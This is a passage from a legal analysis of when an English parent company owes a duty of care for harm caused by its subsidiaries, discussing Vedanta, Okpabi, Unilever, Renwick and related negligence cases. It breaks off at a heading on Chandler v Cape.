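RDS and SPDC denied that any of this amounted to direction or control. They argued that SPDC made all the relevant operational decisions and was itself responsible for implementing the group's standards. They described it as a major, financially independent company that knew more than RDS about oil operations in Nigeria and was better placed to deal with the alleged harm. They also relied on the joint venture agreement, under which SPDC operated the pipelines and the Nigerian state oil company held the majority interest.

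If RDS's witnesses proved all of that at trial, the claimants would probably fail under both routes. But the witnesses had not mentioned the Control Framework or the Executive Committee, so they had not explained how the structure worked in practice. Lord Hamblen said at paragraph 158 that how it worked was very much in dispute.

### Unilever and the crisis plan

In *AAA v Unilever plc* (2018), a Court of Appeal case, a claim against a parent failed although its group had several of the same arrangements. The claimants had worked or lived on a Kenyan tea plantation owned by Unilever Tea Kenya (UTKL). After the presidential election of December 2007, large armed mobs invaded the plantation and attacked people from particular tribes, committing murders and rapes. There were 218 claims, seven on behalf of people the mobs had killed. The claimants argued that Unilever and UTKL should have had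 adequate plans to protect them.

Unilever described its group as a single economic entity and organised it by region, product and function. Its group policies were mandatory, and one required each operating unit to have a crisis management plan. The head of each unit had to confirm every year that its managers had reviewed the risks and planned for them. These confirmations went up through the group to the chief executive. Richard Fairburn, UTKL's managing director, sent his on 19 November 2007, less than six weeks before the election.

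Lord Justice Sales, who had dissented in favour of the Nigerian claimants less than five months earlier, gave the judgment against the Kenyan claimants. Their barrister had accepted that UTKL managed its own affairs, so they argued that Unilever had advised it on handling the risk of political violence. Sales found no evidence that Unilever had given any relevant advice.

The group policy required a plan, but UTKL's own managers wrote it in August 2007. The plan covered election unrest and ethnic clashes, and the managers noted in it that they might have to evacuate an ethnic group if attackers targeted it. UTKL also trained its own staff. Unilever did not dictate or advise on the plan's contents and "simply sought and was given assurance" that a suitable policy was in place.

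Unilever would have had little to contribute anyway. Fairburn said that by 2007 nobody in the group outside UTKL had the relevant expertise, because Unilever had become almost exclusively a consumer goods business. Its consultants' emails about Kenya contained only general, country-wide advice. Under Unilever's crisis policy, regional managers were also to stay out of "the actual detail of the crisis", although they were to provide strategic input at the start.

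Both Shell and Unilever had mandatory policies and annual assurance, so those features alone cannot determine whether a parent owes a duty. The two parents differed in the work they kept for themselves. Unilever checked that its subsidiary had made a plan. The Nigerian claimants alleged that RDS wrote the technical requirements for the pipelines, had expertise that SPDC lacked, and enforced compliance.

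Sales decided *Unilever* before the Supreme Court ruled in *Vedanta*. He quoted the Chancellor's assumption that a parent is unlikely to take on responsibility for its subsidiaries' operations, which the Supreme Court later rejected. His decision did not need that assumption, because UTKL's documents supported its managers' account. A claimant might now argue that the yearly confirmations were supervision within Route 3. Even then, the task Unilever had taken on was to check that UTKL had a plan, and UTKL had one.

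### Renwick and the depot manager

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Thompson v Renwick Group* (2014) concerns the people a parent sends to its subsidiary. David Thompson unloaded raw asbestos by hand at a haulage company's warehouse in Salford and later developed a disabling lung disease. The two companies that had employed him were not worth suing and apparently had no suitable insurance, so he sued their parent, the Renwick Group. The claims in *Okpabi* and *Unilever* reached the appeal courts before any trial, but in *Thompson* a county court judge had already tried whether Renwick owed him a duty. The trial lasted one day, and no relevant company documents had survived.

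Thompson remembered a senior manager, Mr Rushton, arriving from the group's headquarters and eventually taking complete control of the depot. Rushton became a director of the subsidiary in April 1976. The trial judge decided that Renwick had controlled the subsidiary's daily business through Rushton and so owed Thompson a duty of care from that date.

The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed. Lord Justice Tomlinson held that a director who runs a company acts for that company, even if a shareholder nominated him. A parent therefore does not take on a duty to its subsidiary's workers merely by appointing a director with responsibility for their health and safety. A director may also owe duties to the parent if he is its employee or has a separate agreement with it. But the court had no evidence that Rushton had ever worked for the holding company, in which he owned only a few shares.

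Thompson also relied on signs that he worked for one large business. He drove a lorry in Renwick's yellow livery, carried delivery notes with the Renwick name, and collected loads from sister companies' depots. During a dock strike, somebody at Renwick in Exeter arranged a taxi home for him and his colleagues. Tomlinson pointed out that another subsidiary, Renwick Haulage, was based in Exeter and could have supplied both the taxi and the livery. A claimant needs more than "general manifestations of a group identity", according to the law firm Linklaters' commentary on the case, *Parent company liability for subsidiary’s breaches revisited*.

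Renwick's lack of relevant knowledge also weakened the claim. There was no evidence that the holding company did anything except own shares, so Tomlinson saw no reason why it should have understood the danger of asbestos better than its subsidiaries did. In *Chandler v Cape*, by contrast, the parent had a doctor researching the link between asbestos dust and disease.

Tomlinson applied the *Caparo* test, which the Supreme Court has since rejected for claims of this kind, but the rule about nominated directors comes from company law and does not depend on that test. The rule is also compatible with Lord Hamblen's remark about a parent's emissaries. If someone from head office works at the subsidiary, the court must ask whose authority he is using. Thompson could not connect Rushton's work to the holding company. The Nigerian claimants could rely on Shell's Control Framework, under which staff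 could hold authority as members of a Business separately from their authority as employees of SPDC. They would still have to prove at trial that managers used that separate authority to run the pipelines on RDS's behalf.

Thompson also failed to benefit from the fact that the haulage companies operated as a division of the group carrying on a single business. The Nigerian claimants made a similar argument, comparing Shell with Lord Briggs's example of a group managed as one undertaking. But they could also show a reporting line from SPDC's division to RDS's Executive Committee, whereas Thompson had no evidence that the holding company was running the haulage division.

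### Uniform standards and indeterminate liability

The Court of Appeal majority in *Okpabi* had objected that this kind of evidence showed only uniform good practice, and that a duty based on it could make RDS liable to an indeterminate class of people. Simon thought Shell's concern in Nigeria was "to ensure that there were proper controls and not to exercise control". A manual that applies in every country is poor evidence that the parent managed the pipelines in Nigeria.

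The point about evidence is a good answer to a claimant who has only the manual. It is much weaker under Route 3, because a parent can train and audit its subsidiaries in thirty countries as well as in one. The Chancellor accepted that a duty might arise where a parent required its subsidiaries to follow a harmful food recipe and actively enforced it, and such a recipe could be the same in every factory.

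The claimants also had evidence that RDS treated Nigeria differently. Gene Sticco, a former manager at RDS's head office, said the Executive Committee regarded it as one of the two "highest risk countries in the Group". The regional manager there had an unusual direct line to a committee member and could tell SPDC's head what the committee wanted. Sedgwick said her team sent security reports to headquarters daily, if not hourly. The Chancellor thought Nigeria was special only because it had particular problems and was economically important. But Sales inferred from those problems that RDS would want to take direct control if SPDC seemed unable to manage the risk of spills.

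An example illustrates his reply on group size. Suppose a parent owns one pipeline company and sends engineers every few months to inspect the pipes and order repairs. It may well owe a duty to the villagers who live alongside the pipes. The parent then buys 29 more pipeline companies and does the same for each. Nothing has changed for the first villagers, and it would be strange if they lost their protection because the parent had grown. The parent may now owe a duty to many more people, but a court can still identify them by asking who lives close enough to each pipeline for a spill to harm them.

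Lord Hamblen said that Sales's analysis was generally preferable to the majority's, although he did not discuss indeterminate liability separately. Sales's reply is limited because it assumes that the parent has become sufficiently involved in each subsidiary's work. If the parent in the example sent its engineers to only five of the thirty companies, people living beside the other companies' pipelines could not use those visits to show that the parent had managed the pipes near them.

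## Group policies that are themselves defective

People living beside a pipeline may have a claim under Route 2 if the parent's advice or group-wide policy was defective and the subsidiary implemented it as a matter of course, even if the parent's engineers never visited the pipeline. The main support is the passage about "systemic errors" in group guidelines at paragraph 52 of *Vedanta*, which Lord Hamblen quoted at paragraph 145 of *Okpabi*.

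### From a wrong figure to a polluted well

Suppose that under a parent's pipeline manual, every subsidiary must replace a pipe once corrosion has thinned its steel wall to 3 millimetres. The figure should have been 6, but the parent's engineers misread a table. A subsidiary measures one pipe at 4.5 millimetres and leaves it in service. The pipe bursts, and oil gets into a village's wells. To hold the parent liable under Route 2, the villagers would argue that:

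1. the parent issued the rule;
2. it expected its subsidiaries to follow the rule;
3. this subsidiary did follow it, as a matter of course;
4. the rule was wrong; and
5. the error caused the harm, because a subsidiary using the right figure would have replaced the pipe.

Lord Briggs did not set out these steps as a test, but his reasoning depends on all of them.

The villagers can usually prove that the parent issued a manual, because the parent's name is on the cover. Advice is harder to trace, because it may come by telephone from an employee of another company in the group. The Nigerian claimants alleged that RDS had set up a Projects and Technology department to advise SPDC and its other operating companies, and that RDS knew SPDC would rely on its expertise.

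Following a rule "as of course" seems to mean applying it without separately deciding whether it is right. If the subsidiary's engineers had tested their own steel and also arrived at 3 millimetres, the parent could say that the engineers had made the decision themselves.

Neither Lord Briggs nor Lord Hamblen defined a systemic error. The term most naturally means a mistake in the rule, which recurs wherever a subsidiary applies it. The villagers would still lose if every competent pipeline engineer at the time believed that 3 millimetres was safe, because the mistake would not have been careless.

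### Whether the document is enough without enforcement

Under Route 3, claimants rely on what the parent did to make its subsidiaries comply. The villagers in this example instead complain about the figure itself, which would have caused the same damage whether or not the parent's auditors checked that the subsidiary was using it. Evidence of audits might help the villagers prove that the subsidiary followed the manual, but the audits are not part of the wrong they allege.

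In *Developments in parent company liability*, the practising barrister Sheehan (2019) points out that Lord Briggs dealt with flawed policies at paragraph 52 and with enforcement separately at paragraph 53. Sheehan infers that a flawed policy may create a duty by itself. Lord Briggs rejected only the proposition that a parent whose guidelines contain harmful systemic errors could never owe a duty to the people affected. Mondaq's *Vedanta v Lungowe issues in cross border compliance* therefore goes too far in saying that such a parent "will likely owe" one.

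*Breakthrough in parent company liability* (Van Dam, 2021) explains why Route 2 could stand alone. It treats a defective policy as the parent's own harmful act, under the principle in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). In that case the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer could owe a duty of care to someone who drank it without having bought it. That duty did not depend on the manufacturer supervising the drinking, and on this view a parent that issues a dangerous manual can owe a duty without supervising its use.

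Van Dam also concludes that the parent can be liable even if the subsidiary was not negligent. A small pipeline company might act reasonably in trusting a figure from its parent's specialists, and the villagers might then have a negligence claim only against the parent. The Hague Court of Appeal took the opposite view of *Vedanta* in a case about Nigerian oil spills, but van Dam considers this a misreading.

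Wilson (2020), in *When Is a Subsidiary's Negligence the Parent Company's Problem?*, relies on the principle that a person who creates a danger may owe a duty to those it threatens, even if the harm also depends on what someone else does. He compares the parent to a host who keeps pouring drinks for a guest and may owe him a duty even though the guest decides whether to drink them. On this basis, the claimant need not prove that the parent controlled the subsidiary or that the subsidiary relied on the parent, so Wilson expects Route 2 to be easier to prove than the alternatives.

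Wilson's example is *James Hardie Industries plc v White* (2018), in which the New Zealand Court of Appeal considered a parent's liability for products its subsidiary had sold. Wilson thinks a hidden defect in the parent's product specifications would probably create a duty without proof that the parent controlled production. The court was more cautious, noting that the English Court of Appeal had limited liability to policies the parent enforced and saying only that it was "not prepared to put the matter so narrowly at this point".

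The best argument against Route 2 comes from Lord Justice Sales, though he dissented in *Okpabi*. Wilson reports that Sales agreed with the majority that issuing mandatory policies was not enough without enforcement. Sales observed that a company may follow published industry standards as a matter of course, and nobody would say that their publisher controls its operations. Lord Hamblen generally preferred Sales's analysis, but the argument is not a complete answer to Route 2 because he also accepted that group policies may in themselves create a duty.

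Wilson accepts the comparison with industry standards, but only as a reason why an unenforced policy does not amount to control. The comparison does not defeat a claim that the parent created the danger. A publisher of standards might be liable for a careless figure in some circumstances. The parent in the pipeline example is more exposed to liability than most publishers, because it wrote the manual for companies it owned and expected their managers to comply. It could easily foresee that they would use the figure and that people near the pipes would suffer if it was wrong.

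*Chandler v Cape* supports Route 2 less firmly than Lord Briggs implied when he compared a group policy to the unsafe system of work in that case. Sheehan notes that the Court of Appeal based the duty on "an omission to take steps or to give advice", given what the parent knew about asbestos. The parent was liable for failing to warn about a danger at one factory, not for writing a defective policy for many.

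### Why *Okpabi* left the point open

The Nigerian claimants had drafted their particulars of claim before *Vedanta*. They alleged that SPDC had systemically failed to prevent spills, including by not protecting its pipelines against criminal damage, but this concerned the subsidiary's performance. Their complaint about RDS's own standards was too general. Standards can fail to protect people because they are wrong, incomplete or not followed, and the claimants had not identified any provision that was wrong.

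The Okpabi claimants would have found it hard to plead a systemic error in the group policies, because RDS had initially disclosed only a five-page extract from its HSSE Control Framework. A claimant can often plead Route 3 from an annual report that describes the parent's audits, but she needs the text of the standard, and probably an engineer to read it, to plead Route 2 properly. Lord Hamblen said at paragraph 153 that there was "currently" no pleaded systemic error, so he did not rule out a later amendment.

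### Advice that injures someone who never received it

Route 2 also covers defective advice. The leading English case on careless advice is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which the House of Lords recognised that a person who gives information or advice may owe a duty to those who act on it. Lord Devlin described a responsibility "voluntarily accepted or undertaken", and according to the UK Supreme Court, later courts have generally treated his analysis as the clearest. The villagers do not fit this pattern, because the subsidiary acted on the parent's advice and the villagers were hurt without ever having seen it.

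The House of Lords considered a similar three-sided case in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006). The claimant lived in Bangladesh and said his drinking water had given him arsenic poisoning. The council, a British research body, had produced a report on the region's groundwater in 1992. The report covered 31 elements but not arsenic, according to Casemine's case summary, *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council*. *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a note on the Court of Appeal's earlier decision, explains that the researchers did not tell the Bangladeshi authorities they had left arsenic out, and that the authorities took the report to mean the water was safe.

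The House of Lords ended the claim before trial. One judge thought it "bound to fall at the proximity hurdle" because the relationship between the researchers and the claimant was too remote. Tettenborn's *Duties of care* (2006) divides the claim into two complaints. The first, that the council had failed to test for arsenic, concerned an omission. The second, that it had carelessly stated that there was no arsenic, failed because the council owed no duty, even though the claimant had suffered physical injury. *Hopeless claim for arsenic poisoning*, by the law firm Thompsons, adds that no arrangement connected the surveyors with the supply of drinking water.

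*Sutradhar* would help a parent whose subsidiary used a general research paper for a purpose the parent never intended, but it is much less help to a parent that wrote a manual for operating pipelines and sent it to the people operating them.

A boxing case is closer to that situation. Michael Watson suffered permanent brain damage after a title fight in 1991, when treatment for his head injuries came too late. The British Boxing Board of Control licensed him, and the organisers had provided the safety measures its rules required. According to the Law Gazette, those rules did not require resuscitation equipment and staff at the ringside, which could have reduced the damage. Insurance Times reports that the board argued it was purely a regulator and that the boxers, organisers and promoters were responsible for medical care. The Court of Appeal held the board liable in 2000.

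The organisers had in effect implemented the board's rules as a matter of course, and Watson was injured because the rules fell short. *Watson* therefore shows that someone can be liable for writing inadequate safety rules that others carry out. But Watson had to box under those rules, and the board decided who could box, so the case does not show that a parent would be liable if it had published its rules and then taken no further interest in them.

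### Wrong policies and incomplete ones

The board's rules were incomplete but contained no dangerous instructions, whereas the figure in the pipeline manual was wrong. The difference matters because a parent will naturally describe any gap in its policy as a mere omission.

Wilson distinguishes "systemically flawed" policies from "merely ineffective" ones. A parent that prescribes a production process which itself makes workers ill has created the danger. A parent whose safety rules do too little about an existing danger, such as the inherent risk of working with asbestos, has failed to reduce the risk but has not created it. Only a parent that created the danger would owe a duty under Route 2.

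Wilson's approach is hard to reconcile with Lord Briggs's example, quoted in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, of guidelines about "minimising the environmental impact of inherently dangerous activities, such as mining". Mining is dangerous before anyone writes guidelines to reduce the danger, so on Wilson's approach many of the policies Lord Briggs had in mind would fall outside the route he described.

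A better test is whether outsiders would have been safer if the parent had issued nothing. In the pipeline example, the parent did not create the corrosion, but without its manual the subsidiary would have looked up the correct figure and replaced the pipe, so the parent made the villagers less safe. A capability threshold set too high in an AI safety framework could do similar harm if it displaced a safer one.

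The same question can separate omissions that amount to errors from those that do not. Suppose the manual lists inspections, omits corrosion, and requires subsidiaries to carry out the listed inspections and no others. A subsidiary that used to check for corrosion then stops, so the omission has the same effect as a wrong instruction. If the manual covers only welding, the subsidiary has no reason to change how it deals with corrosion. The crisis policy in *Unilever* was similar.

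The difficult case is one where the parent's inspection list omits corrosion but lets subsidiaries add to it. A subsidiary with no expertise might reasonably assume that the parent's specialists had included everything important. But if the subsidiary would never have checked for corrosion anyway, the parent has not made anyone less safe. The villagers would then need to show that the parent had taken on the task of deciding which inspections were necessary, much as the boxing board had taken on deciding what medical care a fight required.

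### Policies that the subsidiary ignored or adapted

If the manual had contained the correct figure of 6 millimetres and the subsidiary had left the thin pipe in place to save money, Route 2 would fail because the policy contained no error. Sheehan reads *Vedanta* to mean that a parent may be liable for failing to enforce a sound policy properly. That reading is right only if the parent has taken on enforcement or publicly presented itself as doing so, because giving subsidiaries good advice does not by itself create a duty to police them.

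The claim also fails if the subsidiary ignored the defective policy, because the policy then did not cause the harm. For example, a wrong figure in the group's manual did not cause a spill if the subsidiary's engineers never opened the manual and never measured their pipes.

Cases where the subsidiary adapts the policy are harder because the parent's error may remain. Suppose the subsidiary's engineers add a millimetre to the manual's replacement threshold because the local soil is wet, raising it from 3 millimetres to 4. A pipe measuring 4.5 millimetres stays in service and bursts. Had they started from the correct figure of 6, they would have set the threshold at 7 and replaced the pipe, so the parent's error still caused the spill.

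The result would be different if the engineers had worked out 4 millimetres from their own tests without using the manual, or if the manual had given the correct figure and they had lowered it, because the mistake would then be theirs. The villagers would see the same burst pipe and the same local figure in all three cases, and would need the engineers' working papers to find out where the figure came from.

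## Public statements that the parent supervises its subsidiaries

Route 4, under which a parent holds itself out as supervising or controlling its subsidiary, depends on what the parent publishes about safety. People who live near a mine or a pipeline can read these publications, but they rarely see the engineers' working papers.

This route comes from paragraph 53 of the *Vedanta* judgment. After describing the active steps that became Route 3, Lord Briggs added that a parent may incur the same responsibility if it claims in published materials to supervise its subsidiaries that closely, "even if it does not in fact do so". Its failure to act may then be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken".

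Suppose one parent announces that all its subsidiaries must inspect their pipelines every year, while another announces that its own inspectors check every pipeline in the group every year. The first has only published a rule, but the second has told the public that it supervises its subsidiaries. If the second parent in fact employs no inspectors, villagers beside a burst pipe cannot use Route 3, because the parent took no active steps, but they can still argue that it should have carried out the inspections it announced.

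### What Vedanta published about the mine

The Zambian villagers' lawyers based much of their case on Vedanta's own publications. Their particulars of claim included 13 pages on the duty of care, quoting passages in which Vedanta described how it set environmental standards for the group, trained people to follow them, and monitored and enforced compliance.

The best known of these publications is the report *Embedding Sustainability*. In the High Court judgment, Mr Justice Coulson noted that the report described Vedanta's own board as overseeing all its subsidiaries. The report's section on discharges into water referred to the problem at the Zambian mine. Vedanta also wrote there that its governance system was meant to stop its operations from polluting rivers and groundwater.

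The Court of Appeal's *Lungowe Ors v Vedanta Resources Plc Anor* (2017) contains further examples. Vedanta said that when it bought the mine's owner, KCM, it inherited old pipelines for tailings (the waste from processing ore) that were "susceptible to frequent leaks". It said it had "immediately designed a comprehensive and well-funded program" to deal with such problems, concentrating on the areas that most affected the surrounding communities. These statements are much more specific than a general commitment to the environment, because Vedanta identified the danger and the people exposed to it, and said that it had designed the remedy itself.

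In court, however, the two companies said that Vedanta had not devised any relevant policy or controlled any material operation. They said it had never operated a mine, could not lawfully operate one in Zambia, and was a holding company with few staff and no mining expertise comparable to KCM's.

If a trial judge had accepted all of that, the villagers would probably have lost under Routes 1 and 3. The same finding might have helped them under Route 4, because it would have meant that Vedanta was not doing the work it publicly claimed to do.

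Coulson thought the most significant evidence was perhaps the statement of Davies Kakengela, a former KCM employee who described Vedanta's control of the company, but Lord Briggs gave more weight to the published statements. He thought they made it well arguable that enough intervention by Vedanta "may be demonstrable at trial" (paragraph 61).

In paragraph 61, Lord Briggs used the statements as evidence that Vedanta had actually intervened in the mine, at a stage when the villagers had not yet seen its internal documents. He did not need to decide what would follow if the statements were untrue, so his remark in paragraph 53 about a parent that does not in fact supervise was not necessary to the result. The villagers' solicitors, Leigh Day, overstated the ruling when they announced that Vedanta "therefore has a duty of care towards the claimants". Vedanta settled the case before any judge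 had to decide whether it owed that duty, and in *Okpabi* Lord Hamblen preferred not to rule on Route 4.

### Failing to protect someone from a third party

When a parent has only published a statement that it supervises its subsidiaries, the complaint against it is that it failed to stop a subsidiary from polluting. English law rarely imposes liability for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. Four recent UK Supreme Court decisions show how narrow the exceptions are. All four are about public authorities, but the court applies the same principles to private companies.

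In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), officers trying to arrest a drug dealer in a Huddersfield street knocked over a frail woman of 76 who was walking past. The court held that the police owed her a duty because the officers had themselves created the danger. Lord Reed contrasted this with a defendant who merely fails to prevent harm by somebody else. Such a defendant normally owes no duty unless he:

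- has assumed responsibility for protecting the claimant;
- has prevented another person from protecting her;
- has a special level of control over the source of the danger; or
- has a status that carries an obligation to protect her.

A party assumes responsibility when, by its conduct or statements, it takes on a task of protecting others, and the law may then require it to take care in doing so. The court considered how little conduct is enough in *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), less than two months after *Vedanta*. The council had housed a mother and her two sons, one of them severely disabled, beside a family that harassed them for years. The sons argued that social workers who knew about the abuse should have used their powers to take them into care.

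Lord Reed accepted that a court can infer an assumption of responsibility from what a defendant does, without an express promise. But the council had only investigated and monitored the boys' situation, as the law required, and that was not a service on which they or their mother could be expected to rely.

The court followed *Poole* in *HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023). Social workers had repeatedly investigated reports that a girl was being abused at home but had left her there, and the court held that they had not assumed responsibility for protecting her. In the case heard with it, another council regularly took a disabled boy into respite care for a night or a weekend. The council was responsible for him during those stays, but that did not oblige it to protect him from his parents when he went home.

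The most recent of the four decisions is *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Police officers attended a crash on an icy road and put out a warning sign while they cleared the debris. They removed the sign and left with ice still on the road. Another car soon skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing him. The court held that the police owed him no duty because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. The result might have been different if they had known, or ought to have known, that their arrival had caused somebody else to stop warning drivers.

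These decisions create difficulties for Route 4. A parent that collects figures on its subsidiaries' spills and publishes them each year is doing something very like the monitoring in *Poole*. The respite case also suggests that any responsibility would extend only to the task the parent claimed to be performing. If the parent said its inspectors checked tailings pipelines, for example, someone hit by a subsidiary's lorry could not rely on that statement against the parent.

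However, a parent company has far more power over its subsidiary than Poole council had over a hostile family. In *Vedanta*, the International Commission of Jurists (2019) and another campaigning organisation pointed out that English law recognises two exceptions. A defendant may have assumed responsibility, or may have a special relationship with the wrongdoer that includes responsibility for controlling him. They gave the example of people who supervise children and must take reasonable care to stop them from hurting others.

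Lord Briggs traced the duty of parent companies to *Dorset Yacht*, which is usually understood as an example of responsibility for controlling a wrongdoer. But ownership gives a parent only the opportunity to take charge, so under Route 4 its responsibility to do so has to come from the published statement.

### Whether the victim must have relied on the statement

If Route 4 protects only people who knew of the parent's statement and acted on it, it is almost useless to people living near a mine. A farmer who drew her water from a nearby stream, for example, is unlikely to have read *Embedding Sustainability*.

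Many cases on assumption of responsibility involve reliance. In *Hedley Byrne*, the claimants had acted on a bank's opinion of their client's finances. Sometimes a person other than the claimant relies on the defendant. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a doctor called an ambulance for a woman having an asthma attack, and it took about forty minutes to arrive. The doctor had believed the ambulance service's assurances that an ambulance was coming and would otherwise have had the patient driven to hospital. The Court of Appeal held the service liable.

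When the duty comes from control over the wrongdoer, the victim doesn't need to have relied on anyone. The International Commission of Jurists cited *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), in which a small boy wandered out of a nursery school onto a road. A lorry driver swerved to avoid him, hit a telegraph pole and died. The council was liable to the driver's widow, although he had presumably never thought about how the school supervised its pupils. The owners of the yacht in *Dorset Yacht* had not relied on the Home Office either.

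The asbestos case *Chandler v Cape* falls between these two groups. Lady Justice Arden listed four circumstances that pointed to a duty. The last was that the parent knew or should have realised that its subsidiary, or the people working there, would rely on it to use its superior knowledge to protect the workers. Reliance by the subsidiary was therefore enough, and the worker did not have to know about that knowledge.

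The same reasoning could help the farmer. Suppose KCM's managers read that Vedanta monitored discharges throughout the group and cut back their own monitoring as a result. The farmer would have lost a protection because of Vedanta's statement, even though she never saw it. She would also have lost one if a government inspector had read the report and decided to spend his time at other mines. If Vedanta ought to have foreseen that, the farmer could also rely on the principle in *Tindall* about discouraging somebody else from helping.

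The farmer's claim is hardest to make when the parent's statement had no effect. For example, the parent announces monthly inspections that never take place, the subsidiary's managers know this and ignore the announcement, and no regulator reads it. The stream would have been just as polluted if the parent had published nothing. To hold the parent liable, a court would have to treat the announcement as a promise to everyone who might be harmed, and English law does not normally enforce a promise if nobody gave anything in return for it or acted on it.

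Lord Briggs did not mention reliance in paragraph 53. But given the four decisions on public authorities, some earlier and some later, a court would probably want evidence that somebody relied on the statement or that the parent exercised some real control.

### Duty or evidence

On one reading of paragraph 53, a parent's published statements can themselves create a duty of care. Tara Van Ho, in *Vedanta Resources Plc v Lungowe* (2020), takes Lord Briggs to suggest that parents that publicly claim to oversee their subsidiaries' standards "assume a duty of care to those harmed by the subsidiary". Robert McCorquodale, in his Cambridge University Press article, calls the passage crucial because it covers both omissions and representations by a parent. Bradshaw quotes Samantha Hopkins, who sees a potentially "straight forward line of liability" where a parent has voluntarily assumed responsibility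 in writing.

On the other view, a published statement is only evidence that the parent was actually involved. Bradshaw comes closest to this view. She says the risk to Vedanta was "not reporting per se" but reporting on how it had implemented a group-wide policy. She does not fully adopt the view, because she accepts that a parent may owe a duty based on supervision it never carried out. She also relies on William Day's argument that a parent can hardly have volunteered for responsibility when the whole purpose of a corporate group is to limit it.

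Day's objection is much weaker after *Okpabi*, in which Lord Hamblen rejected a similar assumption about what parent companies are likely to take on. It still has some merit, because a company that writes a sustainability report for its investors is not obviously offering to protect villagers on another continent.

The judgment's wording does not settle whether publishing such a statement is enough to make the parent responsible or is only evidence of supervision. Lord Briggs said that the parent may be responsible even if it did not supervise. If a statement is only evidence, it should not matter once a court has found that there was no supervision, so anyone who takes that view has to treat his words as a passing remark. But when he came to Vedanta's own statements eight paragraphs later, he asked only whether they showed that real intervention might be proved, which needs explaining if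 publication is enough.

The difference hardly matters before trial, because on either view a detailed public statement that the parent supervises a named mine gives the claimants an arguable case and lets them obtain the parent's documents. If those documents then show that the parent did nothing, the claimants lose on the evidence view but may still win on the other. The evidence view fits better with *Poole* and *Tindall* and also explains why the Supreme Court let the claim against Vedanta proceed.

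Some statements are not entirely voluntary. McCorquodale points out that section 414C of the Companies Act 2006 requires a quoted company's strategic report to include information about environmental matters and social, community and human rights issues. A parent might argue, by analogy with *Poole*, that it does not assume responsibility towards anyone by doing what a statute requires. That argument would be reasonable if the villagers relied on a table of its subsidiaries' emissions. It would be weak if they relied on a statement that the board personally oversees every mine, because the Act requires a company to describe its environmental impact, not to say that it supervises its subsidiaries when it does not.

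### Other claims based on the same words

A false statement about safety can also lead to claims by people who were never in physical danger. Suppose the parent with no inspectors is listed in London. An investor who bought shares relying on its annual report may have a claim under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 if a director knew the statement was untrue or was reckless about whether it was true. A business that signed a contract with the parent because of the statement may sue for misrepresentation. If the parent repeats the statement in advertisements to the public, the Competition and Markets Authority may act under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which prohibits misleading commercial practices.

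These rules protect people who are deciding whether to invest, contract or buy, and they apply because the statement was false or misleading. The farmer made no such decision. She wants compensation for her poisoned water, and she may not need to show that the statement was false. If the parent did employ inspectors and they carelessly passed a corroded pipe, the investor would have no complaint about the report, but the farmer's claim would be stronger because the parent would really have taken on the job of inspecting.

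### Aspirations and disclaimers

A statement is more likely to support Route 4 if it describes what the parent is doing now than if it describes what the parent hopes to achieve. In a policy on water, Vedanta (2020) undertook to apply "a zero-discharge philosophy wherever possible". This wording lets the company decide what is possible and does not specify who will check. One of Vedanta's technical standards, *Environmental Management*, is "mandatory" for all subsidiaries, but a parent can issue a mandatory rule and never enforce it. Vedanta's *Human Rights Policy* (2014), which the group's chief executive signed, names KCM and describes the policy as "implemented throughout their businesses". Only this last statement is a claim that something has happened at KCM, and even it does not identify Vedanta as having ensured it.

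The courts also look closely at what a defendant promised. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang the emergency services because her former partner was threatening to kill her. The call handler said she would pass the call on to the local police force. The police arrived too late to save her. A majority of the Supreme Court held that the handler had not assumed responsibility for the woman's safety, because the handler had promised only to pass on the call. A parent that promises to "promote" good practice among its subsidiaries could make a similar argument, and so could AI developers, because their safety frameworks mix firm and hopeful language.

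A parent may also add a disclaimer, such as a line stating that nothing in the report creates any duty to outsiders. Disclaimers can work. In *Hedley Byrne*, the claimants lost because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". The farmer has read neither the disclaimer nor the rest of the report. If her whole case is that the parent publicly undertook to protect her, she can hardly rely on the report's promise without also accepting its disclaimer.

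A disclaimer is much less useful to a parent that did supervise its subsidiary. If the parent's engineers visited the mine and decided which pipes to replace, a statement in its annual report cannot change that. The disclaimer may also be invalid. Where English law applies, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from using a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, such as ruined crops, the notice must be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords held that the Act applies even to a disclaimer that would otherwise prevent a duty from arising, rejecting a surveyor's argument that such a disclaimer left no liability for the Act to preserve.

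If a parent accurately writes that it sets the standards and that each subsidiary inspects its own pipelines, it is recording that it never took on the inspections, not excluding a liability.

### Withdrawing a statement

A parent that stops supervising its subsidiaries may take down the web page where it claimed to supervise them. Removing the page makes no difference if the spill has already happened, because the court asks what responsibility the parent had when it failed to act. The old page would still be evidence, and the villagers' lawyers may well have a copy.

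Withdrawal before the spill is more useful. A person who volunteers to help does not have to keep helping forever, and *Tindall* suggests that he may leave if nobody is worse off than if he had never come. He may have to warn people who have come to depend on him. In *Mercer v South Eastern and Chatham Railway* (1922), a railway company used to lock the pedestrian gate at a level crossing whenever a train was coming, though it had no obligation to. The company was liable to Mercer, who knew about the practice, found the gate unlocked, walked through and was hit by a train.

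A parent is in a similar position if it has told its subsidiaries that it will inspect their pipelines and they have dismissed their own inspectors. Before it stopped inspecting, it would have to tell the subsidiaries in time for them to hire replacements, and perhaps also tell any regulator it knew was relying on the inspections. Quietly deleting the page that promised the inspections would not be enough. The parent would not normally need to notify the farmers downstream, because the page had not changed what they did.

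## What courts have found after a full trial

Judges have heard the full evidence against a parent company in only a few cases. Vedanta settled before trial, and the *Okpabi* claims against Shell have not yet been tried. An English court found a parent liable under English law in *Chandler v Cape* (2012). A Dutch court applied Nigerian law to Shell's parent company in January 2021, and the English High Court applied Brazilian law to the mining group BHP in November 2025.

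### The asbestos factory in Chandler v Cape

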